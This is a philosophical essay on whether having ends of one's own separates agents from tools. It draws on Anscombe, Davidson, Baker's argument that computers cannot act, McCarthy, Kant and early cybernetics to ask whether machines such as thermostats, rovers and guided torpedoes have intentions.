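# Ends as a Test for Agency: What Separates Agents from Tools and Objects

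## The test and the coffee cup

An intention is a commitment to do something, normally as a means to some end. People ascribe intentions to one another all day, and they also ascribe them, more or less seriously, to dogs, companies, chess programs and cars that will not start. One way of sorting these cases makes ends the test. Before anyone says that a thing intends something, they should find out what ends it has, and whether those ends are anything more than the ends of whoever built it. If none of its ends does the thing itself any good, it is a tool. In steps, the argument runs like this:

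1. An intention aims at an end.
2. So nobody can properly ascribe an intention to an entity without first identifying an end that the entity has.
3. That end must be the entity's own, and not only the end of the person who made or uses it.
4. An entity with no ends that serve itself is a tool, and the intentions behind what it does belong to other people.

No single author makes the argument in exactly this form. James Lewis, a technology-policy specialist at the Center for European Policy Analysis, comes closest in CEPA's *When You Talk to Your Pet Brick, Does It Talk Back?* By Lewis's definition, a machine would have intent if it were "independently deciding" to act and did so to serve "its own interests". He thinks no machine has done that, so AI remains a tool and the people who built it answer for what it does. Lynne Rudder Baker's 1981 argument that computers cannot act, which the essay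 *Machine Intentions* restates, has a similar structure but a different condition. Baker held that agents must be able to form intentions, and that this requires a first-person perspective, which machines lack. A test based on ends looks easier to pass, because a thing might pursue an end without having any perspective.

An end, also called a goal or purpose, is what a thing exists for or what someone does something for. A function is what a thing or a part of a thing is for, and a thing can have a function without pursuing anything. A cup's function is to hold drink, but the cup does not try to hold it. A tool's only ends are those of the people who make or use it, while an agent acts for ends of its own. This definition of an agent is narrower than the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, which includes any being with the capacity to act. It also reverses the usual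 order of explanation. On the standard conception, which the entry traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, a being counts as an agent because it can act intentionally, whereas the test starts from ends and comes to intentions afterwards.

Intention is the least clear of these terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes an intention for the future (to finish an article by the end of the month), the intention with which someone acts (typing in order to write an opening sentence) and intentional action (typing on purpose). Someone who types in order to write clearly has an end. Other intentional acts can lack one, since people doodle for no particular reason and do some things for their own sake. Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), allowed for idle acts of this kind, but argued that there would be no intentional action if "for no particular reason"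 were the only answer anyone could give when asked why they acted. So step 1 is safer as a claim about intentions in general than about every intention.

The computer scientists Luck and d'Inverno (1995) use a coffee cup in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* to show how little a thing needs in order to serve an end. A white china cup can support things and contain liquid. While it sits unused on a table, it is an object. When someone pours coffee into it, it serves the drinker's purpose, and when someone turns it upside down on a stack of papers, it serves a different purpose as a paperweight, though the cup itself has not changed. Luck and d'Inverno call the cup in use an "agent", in the old sense of one who acts for another, and they would say the same of a rock that someone uses to knock in tent pegs. They add that the cup satisfies a goal but does not possess it. Their "agent"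 is thus close to what the test calls a tool. The cup stops at step 2 if having an end takes more than being useful, and otherwise at step 3, because the only end involved is the drinker's.

### Three ways for an end to be one's own

Most of the argument depends on the word "own", which has at least three senses.

An end can be an entity's own *by possession*, meaning that a state inside the entity represents the end or steers behaviour towards it. A commuter who corrects a wrong turning on the way to the station has arriving there as an end in this sense. In the section *Intentions* of *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky asked for both some description of the wanted state and a mechanism that persists until that state comes about.

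An end is an entity's own *by origin* if the entity set it and nobody else did. A woman who decides to learn the accordion has set that end herself. If she also enrols her son in lessons, the end is not his own by origin, even if he practises harder than she does, because she set it for him.

An end is an entity's own *by benefit* if reaching it is good for the entity itself. For example, when a cut heals overnight, the healing is good for the sleeper, even though the sleeper neither chose it nor has it in mind.

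The boy with the accordion has an end that he did not set. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger has set her end and holds it firmly, though the operation does not benefit her body. The answers for the cup and three other cases are as follows.

| Entity and end | Possession | Origin | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee cup: holding coffee | No | No | No |
| Thermostat: a room at 65 degrees | Arguably | No | No |
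| Dog: food | Yes, in some form | Doubtful | Yes |
| Hired assistant: the employer's task | Yes | No, though she took the job | Through her wages |

Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* spells out how the philosopher Daniel Dennett would describe the thermostat in mental terms. On that description, the thermostat wanted the room at 65 degrees, noticed at noon that it was colder than that, and closed the switch because it believed this would warm the room. Even if the wanting isn't literal, something in the thermostat steers towards a temperature, and nothing in a cup does. If the dial slips, the thermostat can even hold the room at 75 while the owner still wants 65. The thermostat therefore arguably passes step 3 if an end counts as its own by possession, but fails if the end must be its own by origin, because a person set the dial. Even if it passes, it fails step 4, since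 a warm room is good for the people in it but not for the thermostat.

A dog that trots to its bowl passes step 4 because food keeps it alive. Origin is harder to settle, because the dog did not choose to be hungry and breeders chose many of its other traits. Even if the dog passes every step, it may lack intentions, since the four steps state what a thing needs in order to have intentions but do not show that it needs nothing more. Davidson thought that beliefs and desires require language, which would rule the dog out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Sterelny's argument that a drive, which need not represent anything, can sometimes explain behaviour as well as a desire can.

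The hired assistant spends her day on ends that her employer set. Even if she were unpaid and the task did her no good at all, she would not be a tool, because step 4 concerns all of her ends together, and many of them serve her, such as eating lunch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related case, adapted from Anscombe, in which a man is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house and keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He wants no harm and intends only to pump, yet he poisons the household intentionally, and the act is his even though someone else set the task.

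If "own" means possession throughout, the argument is about mechanism, and many devices pass the test. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, accept roughly that result. They argue that a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room, checks the dust and switches itself on and off has some claim to be called an agent. So does a sponge larva that swims towards light, but a grain of sand in a current does not. They note that humans mostly set the goals of present AI systems, but they do not think that this is part of the idea of agency.

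If agency depends on where a thing's ends came from, it depends on the thing's history. At a symposium of the Canadian AI consortium IVADO, summarised by Facal (2026) in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that agency means pursuing one's own ends, and that AI systems get theirs from outside. Jeff Sebo, on the same panel, reasonably warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, whom biology and upbringing also shape. Smith, in *A Will Without an Owner*, argues from early Buddhism that nothing fully authors its own ends, and Dennett has argued that even human purposes are not original. Luck and d'Inverno's example of an autonomous thing runs into the same difficulty. Their factory robot fits tyres, recharges when its power runs low, and pauses when it is in danger of overheating. It generates these goals from motivations that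 they label achievement, hunger and self-preservation. But somebody presumably gave the robot those motivations, so a strict requirement about origin would apply to them too.

Benefit depends on whether things can go well or badly for the entity. According to Facal's summary, Clémence Bergerot's criterion for agency was that outcomes matter for the agent itself. Xabier Barandiaran said that living organisms meet a condition of this kind, but current AI systems don't because they don't maintain themselves as organisms do.

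A person who takes the steps of the argument in different senses can accept each one and still reach a conclusion that does not follow. In step 3, "not only its maker's" suggests a point about where an end comes from, while "serve itself" in step 4 is about who benefits, and neither implies the other. For example, a sheepdog herds because shepherds bred and trained it to, but it also benefits, since it eats because it herds. Lewis's definition combines origin ("independently") and benefit ("its own interests") in one phrase, so a machine could fail to meet it in two different ways.

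### What it takes to identify an end

Step 2 is ambiguous as well. Identifying an entity's ends may mean establishing that it has some end, or it may mean saying which end it has. A man striding through a station at eight in the morning is surely going somewhere, but a bystander may have no idea where. The two questions can differ even for a cup. Luck and d'Inverno imagine a waiter who finds a half-full cup of lemon tea on a café table and has to decide whether it is still serving somebody before he clears it away.

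If the test requires only that some end exist, the bystander's ignorance is no evidence that the man in the station lacks one. If it requires that an observer be able to name the end, it is a rule about when people are justified in attributing intentions, and something that fails it may still have intentions. In either case, we need further evidence to conclude that something is a tool when we can't tell what it is after.

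Dennett's work brings the two readings closer together. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) describes the intentional stance as the strategy of predicting and explaining what a system does by attributing beliefs and desires to it and working out what it would be rational to do given them. He holds that any system whose behavior can be predicted and explained this way is an intentional system, whatever is inside it. That leaves little room for ends that make no difference to prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the standard theory of action disagree and think such attributions are appropriate only if the system has the right internal states.

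### Tools that do a great deal

The cup is a misleading example in one respect, because it does nothing, while a tool may do much more. Ferrero (2022), in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, treats the distinction between mere happenings and doings as the first thing to settle about any object or event, and coffee staying in a cup looks like a mere happening.

In *An Agent or a Tool?*, Holtgrave imagines a painter who buys a robot-painter. At first the robot draws single lines well but botches anything complicated. With practice, the painter learns how to instruct it and what to expect from it. A bystander who watches the robot work tells a friend that the robot made the picture. The painter replies that he made it using the robot, as he might have used a pencil. Holtgrave agrees with the painter. He grants that one can describe the robot as a second agent, but thinks this description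 mostly reflects ignorance of how to use it, as when someone burns his hair with a toaster and blames the toaster.

This seems right about the robot, but Holtgrave's reason for it is the painter's know-how, and know-how does not separate tools from people. A theatre director may know an actor well enough to foresee what any instruction will produce, but we don't conclude that the actor is a tool, because he has ends of his own. To show that the robot is only a tool, the painter would have to show that it has no ends of its own, which skill in handling it does not establish.

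### What hangs on the answer

Many of the people who draw this distinction want to know whom to hold responsible. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) lists responsibility, blame, harm and deception among the concepts that depend on intention. Lewis objects to headlines about AI "going rogue" because they shift liability from the programmer to the program. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) responds to the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent and not a tool. She similarly worries that talk of machine agency obscures the people who design and control the machines. The man at the pump is a useful check on this reasoning because he shares the blame for an errand that somebody else set.

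Possession is the sense of having an end that matters for prediction. Someone who knows that a thermostat is holding a room at 65 degrees can predict what it will do when a window opens, without knowing how it is wired or who set the dial.

Whether something can benefit affects whether anyone can wrong it. Smashing a cup harms its owner, but kicking a dog harms the dog, whoever owns it. An entity with no good of its own has no interests to damage, so calling something a tool in this sense means that nobody needs to be careful with it for its own sake. The fact that somebody built a thing and gave it its goals is not enough to justify calling it that.

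## Conceptual analysis: does an intention require an end?

It makes sense to ask about ends first because an intention is a commitment, and a commitment has to be to something. If someone says that a car intends something by not starting, but that it has no end in doing so, it is hard to see what they mean by "intends". Anscombe and Davidson each developed a more exact version of this idea for human beings. They disagreed about whether reasons cause the actions they explain, but both tied acting intentionally to acting for a reason, and a person's reason for doing something is very often an end.

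### Anscombe's question

Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. She had to specify the sense because people ask "Why?" about all kinds of events. A man who says he knocked a cup off the table because a noise startled him has given a cause of what he did, not a reason for doing it. In Anscombe's sense, "Why?" is a request for a reason, and it does not apply if the person did not know he was doing the thing or if the movement was involuntary.

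Anscombe's main example is a man moving his arm up and down at a pump. Asked why, he answers that he is pumping water. Asked why he is pumping water, he answers that he is doing it to replenish the supply of a house and, in the full version of the story, to poison the people who live there. Each answer describes the same action more broadly and gives an end to which the previous one is the means. The last answer gives the intention behind all the earlier ones. The hired man who knows about the poison and pumps anyway differs only in that his answers stop at doing his job.

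Anscombe also argues that someone who does one thing in order to bring about another cannot calmly accept that the first will not lead to the second. Suppose the man says he is pumping to fill the cistern, and a neighbour tells him that the pipe has burst and no water is reaching the house. He can dispute the news, stop, or admit to some other purpose, but he can't agree and carry on pumping to fill the cistern.

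The questions end when the person describes what he wants in a way that shows what he sees in it. Anscombe's example is a Nazi who says that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. Anyone can attack this answer, but asking "What for?" again would miss what he has said. He also names no benefit to himself, so on Anscombe's account a chain of reasons need not end with the agent's own good. She rejected Aristotle's proof that a person's actions must all lead to one final end, but she thought there could be no intentional action without some chains of reasons.

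Not every reason is an end, however. Someone who answers "Why?" with "I killed him because he killed my brother" is citing a past event, and he need not expect the killing to achieve anything further. If we say that his end was revenge, then "end" covers whatever someone has a reason to do, and step 1 of the test is easier to satisfy than it seemed.

### Davidson's pair

Davidson's 1963 paper, reprinted as the first in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), divides a reason into two parts. Someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (a "pro attitude") and believes that his action is of that kind. A traveller who turns left at a fork because he wants to get to Katmandu favours whatever will get him there and believes that turning left will. The attitude does not have to be considered. In one of Davidson's examples, a man has a lifelong yen to drink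 a can of paint but never thinks it worth doing, even when he gives in.

A pair of this kind explains an action under some descriptions and not others. Davidson imagines coming home, flipping a switch and turning on the light, which also alerts a prowler he knows nothing about. His wanting light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, although he did both with one movement. An observer who knew only the effects would not know which one he wanted.

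Davidson also thought that the attitude and the belief must cause the action, because a person can have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason. Even causing it is not enough. *Machine Intentions*, by Don Berkich, adapts one of Davidson's examples to show this. Smith boards a plane marked "London" because he wants to get to London, England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker quietly diverts it to England. Smith's desire and belief caused him to board, and he ends up where he wanted to be, but only by luck. Davidson therefore required the reasons to cause the action "in the right way", a phrase that nobody has found easy to explain.

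In 1963 Davidson expected to explain intending to do something in terms of acting with an intention. By the time he wrote "Intending" (1978), he had come to think that intending was the basic notion and that the other notions of intention depended on it. This limits what ends can establish in a test for agency, because an end, even together with a belief about how to reach it, does not amount to an intention. For example, a man may want to see Katmandu and know which road leads there without ever intending to go.

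### One walk, two explanations

Suppose a man walks to the tap. The obvious explanation is that he is thirsty and believes the tap will give him something to drink, but he may instead want to wash and have mistaken the tap for a shower. Both explanations predict the same walk, so we can't tell from the walk alone what he wants or what he believes about the tap. If we also knew either one, we could work out the other.

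Watching for longer helps, but less than one might expect. A thirsty man will probably reach for a glass, but someone determined to keep the other explanation can reply that he means to pour the water over his head. We would normally dismiss this, and rightly, because of what we already know about people, taps and glasses. We would know much less about an unfamiliar kind of creature or machine.

Chisholm (1957), in *Perceiving*, and Peter Geach (1957), in *Mental Acts*, argued against behaviourism, the proposal to define mental states as dispositions to behave in certain ways. Wanting to wash goes with no particular behaviour until we add a belief about where the water is, and that belief goes with none until we add a desire. A definition of either one in terms of behaviour therefore has to mention the other. Place (1999) lists Geach among the critics of Gilbert Ryle, who gave the best-known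 account of mental states as dispositions. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, applies the same point to animals, whose behaviour shows what they want only if we know what they think, and vice versa.

So an observer has to guess at a thing's ends and beliefs together and see which combination makes the most sense of what the thing does. If ends come "before" intentions, that must be because of what an intention involves, not because observers discover ends first.

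### Acts with no further end

Someone who is asked why she is drumming her fingers on the table may say "No reason." Anscombe thought the question still applied to her, just as the question of how much money someone has in his pocket still applies when the answer is "None." O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, doubts the comparison. "None" gives an amount of money, zero, but "No reason" does not give a reason. It corrects the person who asked, much as "I didn't steal the tarts!" corrects someone who asks why you stole them.

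O'Brien then looks for a weaker version of Anscombe's claim but finds none satisfactory. One version says that the question applies whenever it draws out the special knowledge people have of what they are doing. But then it is the knowledge that distinguishes intentional action, and the question adds nothing. O'Brien thinks it doesn't help to redefine the question as one that merely seeks this knowledge. Another version limits the claim to paradigm cases of intentional action. O'Brien grants that this may be true, but thinks we learn more from it about human adults, who seldom do anything effortful without seeing some point in it, than about intentional action.

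Davidson explained the drummer differently. He thought that when people say they did something for no reason, they mean no *further* reason besides wanting to do it. This preserves the link between intentions and ends, but we would then be inferring that she wants to drum from the fact that she is drumming on purpose, so the want could not have been our evidence that she was doing it on purpose. O'Brien also describes an agent so idle that she does not particularly want to do what she is doing. Davidson could still say that she wants to in some very thin sense, but this would add almost nothing to the claim that she is doing it on purpose.

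Rosalind Hursthouse raised a harder set of cases in 1991, which *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (Scarantino and Nielsen, 2015) reviews along with the replies. A widower rolls around in his dead wife's clothes out of grief, and a woman gouges holes in a photograph of her rival out of hatred. Other people kick doors out of anger, jump up and down for joy, or cover their faces in the dark out of shame. Hursthouse argued that such acts are usually intentional, that the person would not have done them without the emotion, and that he does not believe they will achieve anything he values. She called them "arational" because, without this belief, people do not do them for a reason. She rejected the suggestions that people do these things to express the emotion or because they expect pleasure from them. By contrast, she accepted that a desire and a belief explain why someone runs from a bull, since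 he is simply trying to save himself.

Michael Smith replied that she had overlooked an obvious desire and belief. The widower wants to roll around in his wife's clothes, and he believes that he can do so by doing what he is doing. Smith admitted that this explains little until we add that the widower is grieving. Kovach and De Lancey argued that once we have mentioned the grief, the desire and the belief are superfluous. Peter Goldie thought that a desire to gouge a photograph itself needed explaining. On his account, the woman wishes she could scratch out her rival's eyes, and imagines doing it. But Kovach and De Lancey pointed out that she could imagine this without touching the photograph. Goldie also conceded that his account did not fit someone who kicks a table in anger.

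Scarantino and Nielsen reject the view that a desire and a belief cause such acts. They describe an emotion as a tendency to act that has its own goal and takes priority over other tendencies. Some of the acts Hursthouse describes serve that goal directly. Others are displaced, like an animal's behaviour when its motives are frustrated or conflict. The woman with the photograph looks like a case of displacement if she would rather attack her rival but something holds her back.

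This explanation seems to me better than Smith's, but it does not support the view that there can be intentions without ends of any kind, because it still explains even the displaced acts by a goal. It does undermine the picture of a person who has an end in view and picks a means to it, since the woman need not think that damaging the photograph will get her anything.

### Knowing that without knowing why

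Another difficulty is that an observer can know that an action is intentional without knowing its end. Davidson remarks that when we learn that a man cheated his son out of greed, we may not know exactly what his reason was, but we know that he had one and roughly what sort it was. Or suppose a neighbour spends the night digging a hole in his garden, with a torch and a tape measure. Nobody doubts that he is digging on purpose, though he might be burying a dog, looking for a pipe or starting a pond. It would be a mistake to refuse to call the digging intentional until he explained it.

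A defender of the test might say that we know one of the digger's ends, which is to make a hole. That is fair, and Anscombe's chain shows how we can know someone's nearer ends without knowing the further ones. But then it takes very little to identify an end. We recognise the digging as deliberate and then infer its nearest end, whereas the test was supposed to start with the end and use it to show that the digging is deliberate.

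Step 2 of the test therefore holds as a general condition on having intentions only if it requires that an entity have some end, not that anyone can identify it. Even then, "end" must include things that people do for their own sake, or out of an emotion whose goal they have not chosen. We do have to name an end to attribute a particular intention, such as the intention to poison a household, but we may be sure that someone intends something long before we can name the end.

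### Baker's argument from the first person

All of these examples concern human beings. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, points out that philosophers of action usually ask whether some piece of behaviour was an action or a mere happening, and ask it about healthy adults whom everyone already accepts as agents. With infants, animals and machines, we first need to know whether the thing can act at all. Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, takes up this question for machines. She mentions at the outset the familiar complaint that computers have no natural interests, and puts it aside in favour of a deficiency that she thinks everyone has missed. Her argument has three premises:

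1. An agent must be able to formulate intentions.
2. To formulate intentions, an entity must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.

It follows that machines are not agents, even if they pursue ends that are good for them.

Baker treats the link between agents and intentions as a matter of definition. She adds that people need not put their intentions into words. For example, someone can intend to get to a lecture on time without saying so, even to himself.

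The claim that intentions need a first-person perspective rests on Hector-Neri Castañeda's account of intention. On his view, to intend to do something is to be disposed to think and endorse a thought of the form "I shall do it". Baker argues that no name or description can replace the "I". She imagines a millionaire, J. Johnson, who loses his memory after a kidnapping and ends up working on a sheep farm. He reads about the missing millionaire J. Johnson and so believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but he does not believe that he himself is. Later he wins the lottery and reads that Johnson's business empire has collapsed. He now believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not. Similarly, a man who intends to go home has to think of himself as himself, and not just of somebody who happens to be him.

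Baker first argues that machines lack this perspective because nobody could program it. A program transforms separate items of information by rules, and no rule leads from facts about a person to the realisation "that is me". Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he did not conclude that he was the killer. Baker also argues that better hardware would not supply the perspective, because self-conscious beings cannot be wrong about whom they mean by "I". A woman who says "I have heartburn" may really be having a heart attack, but she can't be wrong about whose chest it is. A computer that prints "I", however, could systematically give answers that are true of the computer next to it.

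Baker concludes that machines cannot engage in intentional behaviour of any kind, and therefore cannot lie, make promises or be malevolent. This conclusion is too strong, given what she says about animals. She allows that dogs do things intentionally in some sense, although she thinks they cannot have the thoughts that full agency requires. If a dog can do something intentionally without being able to think "I shall do it", then a machine's inability to think this does not rule out its doing some things intentionally. Anscombe also ascribed intentions to animals, though no animal can answer her question "Why?".

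### Berkich's reply

Berkich first tightens Baker's argument, which can show that computers *can't* act only if machines necessarily lack a first-person perspective, rather than just lacking one so far. He then denies that intentions require such a perspective, though he does not claim that anyone knows how to program one. He replaces Castañeda's account of intention with Davidson's, which requires only a pro attitude and a belief that cause the action in the right way.

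Baker could answer that the belief itself requires a first-person perspective, because an agent has to believe that *he himself* will achieve something by what he does. Berkich replies that the belief has to be about the agent, but that the agent need not think of it as a belief about "me". This takes a representation of oneself, which is much less than self-consciousness. A map with a dot for the vehicle's own position might be enough, provided that this dot is connected to the steering in a way that the dots for other vehicles are not. Without that connection, the vehicle would be like Johnson on his farm, who has plenty of information about himself but cannot act on it. It is not obvious that the connection has to involve consciousness. Baker herself later described a dog that digs up a bone from its own point of view without any concept of itself, and she distinguished this "rudimentary"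 perspective from the "robust" one that persons have.

Berkich's other argument against the first-person requirement is weaker. He says Thog the caveman would lose precious seconds, and probably his life, if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping a sabre-toothed tiger. But Baker had described intending as a disposition, and Thog can have a disposition to think something without stopping to think it.

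He also objects to her picture of programming, which he compares to a wind-up toy car that follows the notches on a plastic disk. Machines can take in information through sensors, learn by trial and error, run programs that have evolved by mutation and selection, and write new programs. In each case the machine uses information that no programmer put there. This is right, but Baker can still say that no amount of information, from any source, is enough for a machine to think "that is me".

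Berkich's best example is the pair of Mars rovers, *Spirit* and *Opportunity*. Mission control chose where they should go, but the rovers mapped the terrain and compared routes by their slopes and obstacles. Berkich calls this forming intentions of the crudest sort, and admits that somebody still has to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires. His reply makes ends important again, because Baker's argument does not depend on what ends a rover has, whereas on Davidson's account a rover intends to go round a rock only if it has a pro attitude towards getting to the other side. If it does, the rover has an end that did not originate with it, and whether a designed thing can act of its own accord remains open.

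### The controller's question

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that work on AI should start instead with the simplest circumstances in which the concept of intention is useful. In *Remarks on intentions* (McCarthy, 1979), rough notes on a manuscript by John Searle, he imagines a Cessna pilot, 2,500 feet above Concord, California, who calls air traffic control. The controller asks what his intentions are. The pilot would like to cross the controlled airspace on his way to Palo Alto. The controller may give him an altitude and a heading or tell him to stay out, but he intends to get to Palo Alto either way, going around the airspace if he has to.

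The controller needs to know the pilot's intentions because the controller can affect whether and how they are carried out, and because other planes are in the sky. He isn't interested in what it is like for the pilot to have them. McCarthy says that the word "intention" would work much the same way if the pilot, the controller or both were computer programs. If so, the controller's use of the word doesn't depend on Baker's first-person perspective. It also doesn't depend on most of what the test covers. The controller has to know which end the pilot has, not merely that he has one, but he doesn't ask why the pilot wants to go to Palo Alto, whether the trip benefits him, or whether an employer sent him.

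A sceptic can accept all this and say that a program's "intentions" are only a convenient way of talking. McCarthy's example does not refute this, since a concept can be useful without being literally true. McCarthy also noticed a case that his approach handles less well. In an example of Searle's, Bill intends to kill his uncle, and the thought disturbs him so much that he drives badly and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. McCarthy supposes that a jury should convict Bill only of negligent homicide, even though he intended the death and caused it. But suppose a pilot tells the controller he is going to Palo Alto, tries to fly to San Jose instead, and lands in Palo Alto by accident. McCarthy thinks the controller need not care about this case. The jury has to consider how the intention led to the result because it is deciding what to blame Bill for, while the controller only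 has to keep the planes apart.

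## Conceptual argument: having a purpose and serving one

Mission control chose where the Mars rovers should go, so a sceptic may say that the rovers had no ends of their own and only served the purposes of the people who built and directed them. The objection rests on an old argument that whoever makes a thing gives it its purpose, so the purpose remains the maker's. This argument is convincing for cups and beds, but less obviously so for artefacts that steer themselves.

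### Beds and watches

In the second book of the *Physics*, Aristotle separates things that exist by nature from things that exist by craft. Animals, plants and the simple bodies (earth, fire, air and water) each contain a source of their own change and rest. A bed, as a bed, contains no such source. It can burn, but as Fourie explains in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (2025), it burns because it is wood. Aristotle also uses an example from Antiphon, in which someone buries a bed and the rotting wood sends up a shoot. The shoot would grow into wood and not another bed, which a carpenter would have to make.

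A bed's purpose comes from outside in the same way. An acorn grows into an oak because of its nature, but nothing about planks and joints gives them the purpose of being slept on. That purpose belongs to the people who make beds to sleep in and keep using them for that.

Aristotle considers an apparent exception, a doctor who cures himself. The source of the cure is inside the patient, but only because the patient happens to be a doctor. One could say the same of a self-repairing machine, which contains some of an engineer's skill. But later in the same book Aristotle says that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, it would produce ships by nature, and that nature most resembles the doctor who treats himself. So the more of the craft builders put inside a machine, the less we can learn about it from his contrast.

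Aristotle's contrast between natural and made things is also a poor guide to agency. He thought that fire rises and earth falls by their own natures, so a flame has the inner source of change that a bed lacks, but a flame is not an agent.

A watch is a harder case than a bed because it keeps moving after its owner winds it. Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), therefore asks what produces a thing's parts rather than what moves them. In section 64 he says provisionally that something is a natural end if it is both cause and effect of itself. His example is a tree, which fits this description in three ways. It produces other trees of its species. It produces itself as an individual by turning what it absorbs into its own substance. Its parts also sustain one another, since the tree grows its leaves but would die if it kept losing them.

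Kant says in section 65 that the parts of a natural end must be possible only through their relation to the whole, and must also produce one another. A watch meets the first condition, since nobody would make a balance wheel except as part of a watch. It fails the second because one wheel moves another but does not produce it, and a watch does not replace a missing part, repair itself or make other watches. Each part is there for the sake of the others, but a watchmaker who had the whole in mind produced them all. Kant says that a machine has only the power to move, whereas an organism also has a power to form. In section 66 he concludes that everything in an organised product of nature is both an end and a means.

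Kant thought that people have to treat organisms as if they were purposive in order to study them, but that this does not entitle anyone to say that nature really acts for ends. He did not conclude that trees want anything. His contrast between organisms and watches also depends on how a thing is put together rather than what it does, so a tree would pass his test even though a machine that hunts down ships would not. Most of his reasons for treating the watch differently would not apply to a machine that made and replaced its own parts, although somebody would have had to build the first one.

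### The torpedo and the gun

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between a present state and an intended one. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they developed this idea into a general account of purpose. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed classifying the behaviour of anything by its inputs and outputs, ignoring what it is made of.

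In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow define behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, so a thrown stone's flight is not active. Active behaviour is purposeful if someone can interpret it as directed to a goal. They define a goal as a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

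Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they think voluntary action gives the notion of purpose a basis in fact. When someone decides to drink from a glass, the movements follow without the person choosing a sequence of muscle contractions. An experimenter who stimulates the motor region of the brain can produce the movements but not the purpose.

They did not think that every machine is purposeful. People design a roulette wheel to have no purpose in where it stops. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it doesn't move towards any particular final condition. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but hitting the target is not part of how it works, since it fires just as well at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, is "intrinsically purposeful".

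The difference between the torpedo and the gun is negative feedback. In a torpedo that follows sound, for example, it might work like this:

1. Underwater microphones in the torpedo pick up the noise of a ship's propellers.
2. A circuit compares the direction of the noise with the torpedo's heading. The difference is the error.
3. The circuit turns the rudder in the direction that makes the error smaller.
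4. The torpedo now has a new heading, and the ship has moved, so the microphones pick up a different signal and the cycle starts again.

The feedback is negative because the signal opposes the error. In an amplifier with positive feedback, part of the output adds to the input and does not correct any error.

Negative feedback can also increase the error. Suppose the torpedo is pointing 20 degrees to the left of a stationary ship, and in each cycle it turns back by *g* times the error. The new error is then (1 − *g*) times the old one. If *g* is 0.5, the error falls to 10 degrees, then 5, then 2.5. If *g* is 2.5, the torpedo swings to 30 degrees on the right, then 45 on the left, and soon loses the ship. In this simple model, the error shrinks only if *g* is between 0 and 2.

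Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same failure in a machine that follows a moving light, and compare it with the effects of disease in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. A patient with this disease shows no obvious trouble at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They suggest that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement. This link between a failure of purpose and a specific kind of fault is a good reason to take their proposal seriously as science.

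They then distinguish feedback that follows a goal's current position from feedback that predicts its future position. An amoeba moves towards a source without anticipating its path, but a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting the paths of both the target and the stone. None of this requires the future to cause the present, the worry that had led many scientists to stop talking about purposes. The torpedo turns because of the signal it is receiving now, not because of the later explosion.

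The paper says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, but then divides purposeful behaviour into kinds with and without it. A snake that strikes at a frog belongs to the kind without, because the strike is over before any new signal could alter it. The two claims are perhaps consistent here if the snake needs a signal from the frog only at the start. But the same group includes a machine that someone has set to hit a luminous object, even though it cannot detect light. It is hard to see how this machine differs from an aimed gun. If the gun has no purpose of its own, neither does the machine, and only cases where the thing itself responds to its target support the distinction.

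### Taylor's objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor criticizes the definitions one by one. He notes that if behaviour is any change relative to surroundings, a completely static object behaves whenever other things move around it. A lamp post would behave whenever traffic passed. He also points out that the paper he is criticizing uses "correlation" once and never defines it, and he takes it in its ordinary sense of some mutual relation between two things. A boulder that rolls into a valley ends up in a definite spatial relation to the valley floor, so the definition does not exclude it unless we can say why rolling downhill is not "directed" to the bottom.

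Taylor also doubted whether anyone can identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly relying on human purposes. We single out the torpedo's collision with the ship from the many relations it will have with other objects, and an obvious explanation is that we know why navies buy torpedoes.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. In a passage quoted in *The Things We Do*, they described a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether it was controlled by a human driver or by mechanical sensors and controls. They also complained that Taylor had given no account of purpose himself.

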